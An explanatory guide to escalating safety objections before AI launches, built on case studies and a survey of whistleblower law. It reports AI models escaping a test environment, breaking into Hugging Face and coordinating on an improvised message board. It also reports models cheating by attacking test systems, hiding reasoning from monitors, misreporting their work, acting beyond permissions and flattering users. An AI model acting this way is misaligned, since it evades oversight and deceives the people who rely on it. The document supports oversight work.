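At a frontier laboratory, the engineer should also send the formal report on the first day, since work on it can continue after the launch. At OpenAI, the engineer would contact the Safety Advisory Group and Compliance on Friday, give the exact launch time, and ask Compliance to refer the request for a hold to the Safety and Security Committee. At Anthropic, the engineer would first write to the Responsible Scaling Officer if the launch might breach the scaling policy.

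Lowe can skip a step if the next person up ordered the launch, or if waiting would leave the person above too little time to act.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was much too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or its most important technical secrets. He raised this security concern with people higher in the company, much as an engineer might raise a gap in safety testing.

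Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he first shared the memo with colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. The directors pressed the company's leaders about security. By his account, the leaders were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning for it.

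OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. By his account, it accused him of leaking information because he had sent three outside researchers a document about preparing for advanced AI. He said that sharing ideas like this was normal at the time and that he had removed sensitive material first. He also said OpenAI had told him the security memo was why he was being fired instead of warned.

OpenAI disputes this. A spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but they hadn't led to his departure. She said OpenAI also disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security.

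The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed him. If his account is right, the memo got the directors to act, and he lost his job for sending it. He had no published policy to cite when he wrote to them, because OpenAI first published one in October 2024. An engineer there can now ask Compliance to refer a concern to the board's committee, which is slower than writing to a director but harder for a manager to call disloyal.

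A similar dispute broke out in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, they say the company punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. In a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other groups, Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI had encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations, and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the dismissals as evidence that leaving AI companies to regulate themselves is dangerous, though he helps lead AIWI and so is hardly neutral. Whether OpenAI or the researchers are right, staff may well become more cautious.

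In both disputes, the alleged offence was mishandling information, not raising a concern. An engineer who plans to go to the board should therefore get written permission before showing any related document to outsiders, even if colleagues routinely share similar documents.

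## Releases that went ahead despite staff concerns

An engineer can object through every proper channel and still fail to stop a release. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have each released an AI system, or run the tests leading up to a release, after their own staff raised concerns. In the five best-known cases, the concerns varied in how specific and how early they were.

| Case | What staff raised | When | Specific enough to act on? |
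|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard, 2023 | A plea not to launch, and a risk evaluation that found it unready | Before release | The evaluation probably was, the plea wasn't |
| Microsoft's image generator Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Prompts that produced harmful pictures | About nine months after release | Yes |
| OpenAI's model GPT-4o, May 2024 | Too little time for safety tests | Before release | Yes |
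| An update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | Behaviour that "felt" slightly off | Before release | No |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Poor monitoring, then signs that models were getting round their isolation | From months to two weeks before a breach | Yes, especially the later signs |

### Google's Bard

In early 2023 Google was preparing to release Bard, its competitor to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Employees who tried it called it a "pathological liar". On subjects such as scuba diving and landing a plane, it gave advice that "would likely result in serious injury or death", according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. That February an employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Almost 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed.

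Google's own reviewers also objected to releasing Bard. They evaluated the risks and concluded that it could cause harm and wasn't ready, Digital Trends reports. In March Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled these members of her team. She said the decision wasn't hers alone, according to 9to5Google.

Google was in a hurry because it saw ChatGPT as a competitive "code red", according to PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot*. The reviewers also had little formal power. Two employees said ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary, except in sensitive areas such as biometrics, according to Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat*.

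Google opened early access to Bard that month, with a notice that it might display inaccurate information. The notice is little help to a diver who can't tell which answers are wrong. In Google's favour, early access is a kind of staged release, and people were already using a rival chatbot that made similar mistakes.

These accounts are all based on a Bloomberg investigation, which drew on 18 current and former Google workers and screenshots of internal messages, according to TechYes. Those sources are good evidence of what staff thought. But Google hasn't published the risk evaluation, so outsiders can't tell what the reviewers wanted fixed or how long the fixes would have taken. Google replied that it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles, and that ethics remained a top priority. It gave no reason in either statement for overruling the evaluation.

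The February message came in time, but it contained nothing readers could check, and its only proposal was to cancel the launch. None of its 7,000 readers had to answer it. Bard's dangerous advice would have made a much better objection. An engineer could have asked Bard 50 questions about diving, flying and medicine, had experts mark the answers, and proposed that Bard refuse those subjects until it passed. Google could have agreed to that and still launched in March.

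### Microsoft's Copilot Designer

Microsoft introduced its image generator in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), and later renamed it Copilot Designer. By the time of the dispute it ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, so Microsoft, like the insurer, was responsible for a product built on another company's model.

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, worked on red-teaming, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft employee*. He found that an image-generation tool could produce harmful pictures even when the user asked for nothing harmful. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, reports his main example, in which he typed only "car accident" and some of the pictures included a sexualised image of a woman. Jones also reported violent images, underage drinking and drug use, and misuse of company trademarks.

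Jones first warned Microsoft in December 2023, according to Windows Central. Microsoft advised him to take his findings to OpenAI, and he did. That month he also posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He later wrote to the board that a manager had told him Microsoft's lawyers "demanded that I delete the post", "which I reluctantly did".

Jones repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw its Copilot image creator until it had better safeguards. When Microsoft refused, he asked it instead to warn users and change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to adults-only, according to Kowatek's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. Jones attributes the refusal to Microsoft as a whole, so it isn't clear who made the decision or why.

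On 6 March 2024, after three months of trying, Jones sent letters to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He asked the board for an independent review. He had already met US Senate staff, and also took his concerns to the attorney general of Washington state. The FTC confirmed it had his letter but declined to comment further.

Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's work in testing its technology and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". Jones says he spent three months trying to get the problems fixed. Both accounts could be true if he raised the problems with several teams but not through the formal channel Microsoft meant. An engineer can avoid a dispute over whether concerns were properly reported by using the formal channel early and keeping the acknowledgement.

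Soon after the letters became public, the tool began to block prompts such as "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", according to The Decoder (2024). It also refused to draw children playing assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that repeated violations would get them blocked. It still produced violent car-crash scenes and Disney characters. Microsoft told CNBC that it constantly monitors and adjusts its filters, so the letters may not have caused the changes, though the timing suggests they did.

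The remaining car-crash images show the limits of blocking words. "Car accident" is an ordinary request, and blocking it would also stop people from making road-safety posters. The problem was what the model added to the pictures, so Microsoft needed to check them as well as the prompts.

Jones's objection was the most specific in the table. He gave the exact prompts, so anyone with access could repeat the test, and CNBC produced similar images. He also had evidence that a fix was possible. ChatGPT used the same OpenAI model, but Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems. Engineers who build on another firm's model can make the same comparison. If another product built on the same model handles the same request safely, the manager can't easily argue that the fault is in the model and therefore beyond the company's control.

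His evidence came too late to influence the original release. By then Microsoft had to consider withdrawing a tool people were already using, which is harder than delaying a launch. The insurer can look for this kind of failure before release by including many ordinary requests in its tests, since red-teamers who try only hostile requests may never type "car accident".

### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 after testers squeezed its safety evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees, according to a July 2024 Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, which covers catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. If the risks were high enough, the framework called for outside auditors and human evaluators with advanced training in biology.

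Three people, speaking anonymously for fear of retaliation, told the Post that safety staff had felt pressed to hurry to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left the company in February, separately described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

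The staff who complained expected the model to pass. They objected because the schedule left so little room for it to fail.

A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave the Post a more favourable account. He saw that time would be tight and raised it with company leaders in April, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

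The fallback plan is worth copying because it let the leaders keep their date whatever the tests found, which made a bad result much easier to accept. Lowe could ask Birch for a similar plan before the insurer repeats the hidden-instruction test. If the agent fails, the company could launch a version that reads documents and drafts a decision but can't change a record or send anything to a customer. The team would have to test that version too.

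A fallback only helps if someone has time to notice that the company needs it, and OpenAI's advisory group was short of time.

OpenAI launched the model in May as planned, but held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The Post didn't report that the rushed tests had missed a catastrophic risk. Spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but agreed that the timing was "squeezed".

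Held also said that OpenAI would allow more time in future, but didn't say how much. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting only days. An engineer who is promised "more time next time" should ask how many working days that means and get the answer added to the release process.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of a bad release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post about the problem (copy on Longterm Wiki).

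During training, OpenAI's models write answers, reward signals score them, and the models become more likely to produce answers that score well. The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

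No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the process. The safety tests that could block a release checked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact), but it used those results more to track progress than to block a release.

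Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Before this launch, some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

The model did well in the automated tests. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of everyone else, and the users who got it seemed to like it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but launched it because of the positive signals from users. It now calls this "the wrong call" and does not say who made the decision.

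The A/B test was poor evidence on the question the testers had raised. People tend to enjoy flattery, so they could easily rate a sycophantic model above an honest one. When a manager cites a favourable number, an engineer can ask whether the suspected problem would actually lower it.

"Felt slightly off" was also a hard objection to act on, though an uneasy tester could have measured the problem in an afternoon. Suppose she writes 50 messages in which a user announces a bad plan, such as stopping prescribed medicine without telling a doctor, and sends each to both the old and new versions. If the old version endorses 4 of the plans and the new version endorses 19, the difference is too large to put down to chance, and a reviewer can weigh it against the users' ratings. If the two versions score about the same, she can withdraw the objection or look for another explanation for her unease.

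OpenAI's decision was easier to defend before the launch than afterwards. Expert testers must sometimes dislike a model that turns out to be fine, and companies have little reason to publish those cases, so one failure isn't enough to tell how often a hunch should stop a release. But a hunch shared by several experienced testers is a good reason to spend a day or two finding out what caused it.

OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night, to reduce the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act this quickly because it still had a working older version, but it couldn't undo the effects of advice people had already followed.

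The company then changed its release rules. It said it would formally treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned early trials for volunteers in some cases, and promised to explain known limitations even in minor updates.

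If the new rule about testers' judgement had existed earlier, the people who felt that something was off could have cited it. An engineer at OpenAI should check whether the rule is still in force, because the company has rewritten much of its safety process since 2025. At another company, Lowe could propose a modest version in which, if two experienced testers independently report the same unease, the release waits until somebody has looked into it.

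### The missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model involved had not yet been released to the public. But staff had warned about how OpenAI was running such tests and were told, among other things, about the pressure to release.

Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives with concerns that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees told the New York Times, whose article Business Standard republished, that the company added no further security measures. The release date seems to have limited how closely the company supervised the tests.

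OpenAI's own investigation later supported the two employees. Before the breach, the company already used software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran the software on many of its training runs but not on the tests that led to the breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved that version using lessons from the incident, so the one it had that spring might have done less well.

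The company also missed more specific signs:

| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Saw models reaching the internet without permission and one using an improvised message board |
| 27 June | On-call staff | Traced a security alert to models using the message board, and decided not to stop the test |
| 5 July | The security team and the leaders handling the incident | Opened an incident after a system failed, made repairs and let testing resume |
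| 11 July | | The models began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | The security team | Investigated another alert and began stopping the tests |

OpenAI's technical report describes the decision of 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This was the clearest missed opportunity, because the staff on duty had a specific alert, had found its source and still had two weeks to act. They may have had a reasonable explanation for what they saw. Security teams deal with many alerts that turn out to be harmless, and stopping a large test is expensive.

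The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI knew about the internet access in late May, which is true of one team. That team's observation was specific, but it hadn't reached the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July. They didn't know about the message board or understand how much the messages mattered, and they repaired the systems and restarted the tests without the fact most likely to have changed their minds.

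Responsibility is hard to assign because executives answered the emails, on-call staff handled the June alert and other leaders dealt with the July incident. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, employees say that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, are responsible for most everyday security decisions. That doesn't show that either made these decisions.

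Employees and independent security researchers described a wider pattern in which OpenAI didn't prioritise security, both in testing its models and elsewhere in the company, according to the same Business Standard article. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesman, said OpenAI takes every safety report and concern seriously and has dedicated channels for them, but acknowledged that it needs to improve its safety work faster.

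OpenAI accepts that it missed the signs, though its wording varies. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day that they "should have", which is closer to admitting a mistake.

The company has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams have to respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. It now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It also paused some of its work on models and delayed a planned release.

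For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects the staff on duty to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unlike Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, they don't have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a test. The insurer could adopt the same rule for its claims agent. If nobody could explain a suspicious payment by the agent within half an hour, the person on duty would switch the agent off without having to ask Birch first.

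## Releases that were delayed or dropped

OpenAI and Anthropic have also held AI systems back over safety concerns. In one case, researchers reported poor test results and OpenAI cancelled the launch. In other cases, the company's chief executive announced a delay, and outsiders don't know whether any engineer had asked for one.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

In July 2025, about a week before OpenAI planned to publish the weights of a model, Sam Altman announced that the company would wait. He wrote that it needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

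Altman based his argument for the delay on the kind of release. He didn't describe a failed test or mention who had asked for the delay. An engineer whose company plans to publish weights can therefore use the same argument without having found a problem.

This was the second delay, since OpenAI had first planned the release for earlier that summer. Altman set no new date, but OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, soon afterwards, on 5 August.

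### ChatGPT's "adult mode"

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, and OpenAI planned to launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote the rules for using OpenAI's products, told colleagues that she opposed it. Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that she also believed the company's safeguards against child exploitation content were too weak and that it wasn't doing enough to keep adult content away from teenagers. A council that advised OpenAI on well-being and AI asked the company to reconsider the release, TechSpot reports.

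Neither article mentions any test results. The concern about teenagers would have been fairly easy to measure, for example by counting how often the age check classified a minor as an adult.

OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company accuses her of sex discrimination against a male colleague and denies that her departure was related to concerns she had raised. Beiermeister told the Journal, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." Landymore hints that the accusation may be connected to a women's mentoring programme she had started, but offers no evidence.

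In March OpenAI shelved the feature. It isn't publicly known who made that decision. The company gave up possible revenue while it expected to lose billions of dollars a year. TechSpot values the adult entertainment industry at close to $200 billion.

Two months after Beiermeister lost her job, she got the result she had argued for. The order of events doesn't show that her objections stopped the feature or got her dismissed. Proving retaliation takes evidence that links the objection to the punishment.

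### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition from its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

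The concern came from OpenAI's own evaluations and from expert assessments, not from any publicly known staff protest. The test results had come in over a few days, and the company reached its conclusion the night before the announcement.

Later tests strengthened the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can build attacks from known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, a web browser component. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical.

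OpenAI's leaders had already committed, through the framework, to require safeguards during development if a model reaches the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans". The company paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also told the US government about the delay voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

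OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research", though some of this came from the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The company also estimates that for every 100 units of computing power used to run the models it monitors, the monitoring uses roughly another 20.

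The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* argues that nobody would pay that much to watch a problem they thought they had solved. Customers are affected too. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix security holes.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. A limited set of organisations got it first and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, while only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest cyber abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that businesses went first so they could fix their own weaknesses.

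By then OpenAI had evidence that the safeguards worked better than before. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the company gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did.

But OpenAI found that Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to reconsider the release. *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026) quotes a 29 September post in which he wrote that he was still waiting for answers to his questions.

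An engineer can learn most from the phrase "cannot rule out". OpenAI slowed down before it knew whether Astra was Critical, so nobody had to prove the danger first. The insurer could write a similar rule into its test plan, such as "If the tests can't rule out more than 200 harmful actions a day, we will delay the full launch." Lowe would then only have to show Birch the calculation.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

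OpenAI planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. Zeff (2026), who wrote the original report for the Wall Street Journal, says in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers raised safety concerns about the model during internal testing. On 28 September the company confirmed that it wouldn't release it.

The tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its authority more. It didn't always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls this combination potentially dangerous. A user can correct an agent that oversteps only if the agent reports what it did.

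There was also a case for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which wrote better than earlier models and completed more difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". An agent that stops to ask about every small step isn't much use. Jain explained the decision publicly, but the press reports don't make clear who made it or how far the model's scores fell short.

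The cancellation came at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference (CNA, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*, 2026). But customers had been using GPT-6 Astra for less than four weeks, so the company still had a new and very capable model to sell, which probably made the decision easier.

OpenAI said it would concentrate on making its next models safer, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so skipping a version made customers wait no more than about seven weeks longer for a new one. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

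The researchers' comparison with the previous version is worth copying. A manager can dismiss a finding that an agent sometimes acts without permission, because almost any agent will. It is harder to defend replacing an agent with one that acts without permission more often. The insurer has no earlier claims agent, but Lowe could compare the new one with the human claims handlers, who also make wrong payments.

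### Anthropic's pause on general releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Amodei had the authority to pause releases because he is one of the two people who decide what Anthropic may deploy. It isn't publicly known whether staff had asked for the pause.

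During the pause, Anthropic can't sell its newest models to the general public, but its competitors can still sell theirs. In February, Anthropic cited much the same problem to justify weakening its written promise to pause. The pause was less than a week old in early December, so it is too early to know how much business Anthropic will lose or what will end the pause.

A company can sometimes avoid a complete pause by releasing a more restricted version. Anthropic did this in June with Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. Dianne Penn, a head of product there, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

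Tying a pause to a condition instead of a date means nobody has to guess how long the repair will take. But people need to be able to check the condition. If the insurer held back its agent "until the filters improve", Birch could declare them improved the next morning. A condition such as "until the filters block 195 of these 200 attacks" would be much harder to dispute.

### What the cases have in common

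The two Astra cases have the most detailed public evidence, and in both it came from measurements. But measurements alone aren't enough to hold back a release, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite finding it harder to monitor. One possible reason is that GPT-6 Astra evaded monitors mainly when testers told it to, while GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have affected ordinary users.

OpenAI pointed to a published threshold only for GPT-6 Astra. It had first published its framework in December 2023, long before its models came near the Critical level, so nobody could easily accuse the testers of inventing a standard to stop this launch. Jain also referred to a "bar" for GPT-6.1 Astra, but the public can't check where it was.

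In every case the concern reached someone who could say no and did, unlike at Google before the launch of Bard.

That person could also have approved the release. Jackson credits OpenAI for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company shouldn't make that decision. Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London, made a similar criticism, according to Sunil. Van Hollen also welcomed the decision but wrote that without mandatory testing standards the public is "just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing".

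### What staff objections may have caused

Companies rarely explain how much each reason counted. The other pressures in this table are plausible causes, not established ones.

| Case | Evidence that staff or their tests mattered | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Altman asked for more tests | Fear of a public failure that OpenAI couldn't reverse |
| Adult mode | Beiermeister and the advisory council objected | Legal risk over minors, cost, press coverage of her dismissal |
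| GPT-6 Astra | Test results triggered a written rule | The Hugging Face breach, government interest |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers raised concerns from internal tests | Scrutiny after the breach, a weaker product, GPT-6 Astra already on sale |
| Anthropic's pause | Many employees doubted that the strongest models were safe to release | Press coverage of those doubts six days earlier |

The case that staff influenced the decision is strongest for GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers raised concerns before the planned launch, and the head of safety systems said OpenAI cancelled it because of test failures. Press coverage can't have caused the cancellation, because OpenAI had already decided by the time the Journal published its report. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) notes that the company confirmed the news later the same day.

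Earlier publicity may well have made OpenAI more willing to listen. The Next Web reports that fifteen state attorneys general had ordered the company to preserve evidence from the Hugging Face incident. Business customers are also unlikely to want an agent that misreports its work and uses tools without permission. Because their concerns matched the company's commercial interests, the researchers were in a much easier position than Beiermeister.

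The order of events is weaker evidence that GPT-6 Astra's score caused its delay. Earlier in the week of the announcement, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was already slowing its research to improve security, so some of the delay would probably have happened even if Astra had scored lower.

An engineer can use these other pressures honestly. If a missing test also creates a legal risk or would embarrass the company in front of a large customer, the engineer should include that in the objection, because Birch may care more about losing the contract than about the rule of three.

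### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Most objections never become public. Journalists won't write about Lowe's objection if Birch agrees on Friday to wait two days, or if she refuses and nothing goes wrong. If the agent does cause harm, the insurer may settle with the customer without anyone outside learning that Lowe had warned about it.

The public cases could make objections seem less effective than they are. Suppose, as an invented example, that engineers raise 100 objections. Sixty lead to a delay, 30 fail without harm, and 10 fail and harm follows. If the public hears about three of the delays, one of the harmless failures and five of the harmful ones, objections will seem to work a third of the time, when they work 60% of the time.

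The bias can also make objections look more effective than they are. A company that delays a release for safety has a good reason to announce it, and employees who lose an argument may be afraid to talk. If companies announced 30 of the 60 delays and the public heard about only two of the failures, objections would seem to work 94% of the time. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so an engineer can't use the publicly known cases to estimate the chances that an objection will work.

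GPT-6 Astra may be the first public example of a frontier laboratory slowing a model because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Laboratories may have done the same before without announcing it, since a model that was never announced can be dropped without outsiders noticing.

All the delays described here also come from two laboratories that reporters watch closely. An insurer that postpones an AI claims agent doesn't get that attention, so there is almost no public evidence about delays at ordinary companies.

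The engineer's own company may have a better sample. The tickets for its last 20 launches should show how many had unfinished tests, how many of those were delayed, and what the late tests found. If three launches were delayed and two of the late tests found a serious fault, Lowe can make a stronger argument to Birch from those records than from anything that happened at OpenAI.

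## What the law protects when the report stays inside the company

Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. No general law forbids dismissing someone for asking to finish a test. An engineer's protection depends on where they work, whether they count as an employee and what their report alleges.

The laws in this table all protect some reports made inside a company.

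| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom inside the company | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee | A breach of law | Someone with authority over them, or an employee who can investigate or correct the problem | Damages, temporary court orders, lawyers' fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California Labor Code 1107.1 (part of SB 53) | Covered employees of frontier developers | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Someone with authority over them, or a covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | As above |
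| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor | Reinstatement, lost pay, lawyers' fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | The company's reporting channel | Compensation and interim relief, under national law |
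| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees, agency workers and some contractors | A breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, and some other wrongs | The employer | Compensation with no upper limit |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of public companies and of their contractors | Fraud against shareholders, breaches of financial regulations | A supervisor, or someone who can investigate | Reinstatement, lost pay, lawyers' fees |

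### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 covers every industry and protects employees who report only to a manager. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a breach of a law or regulation, so a reasonable mistake is still protected. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), California's Supreme Court ruled that the section also protects reports of things the employer already knows about, so a manager who has seen the list of missing tests can't use that as a defence.

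But a launch with unfinished tests often violates only the company's own plan. To rely on section 1102.5, the engineer has to identify a law that the launch would break, which at a large AI developer may be SB 53.

### What SB 53 adds

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

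Section 1107.1 lets covered employees of these companies report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a catastrophic risk, and that this risk puts people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

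- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

A fall in share value doesn't count as damage. The harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition, however much damage it does.

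A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The institute thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. A broad reading could cover anyone in information security, while a narrow one could cover only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risks, so the courts may have to decide.

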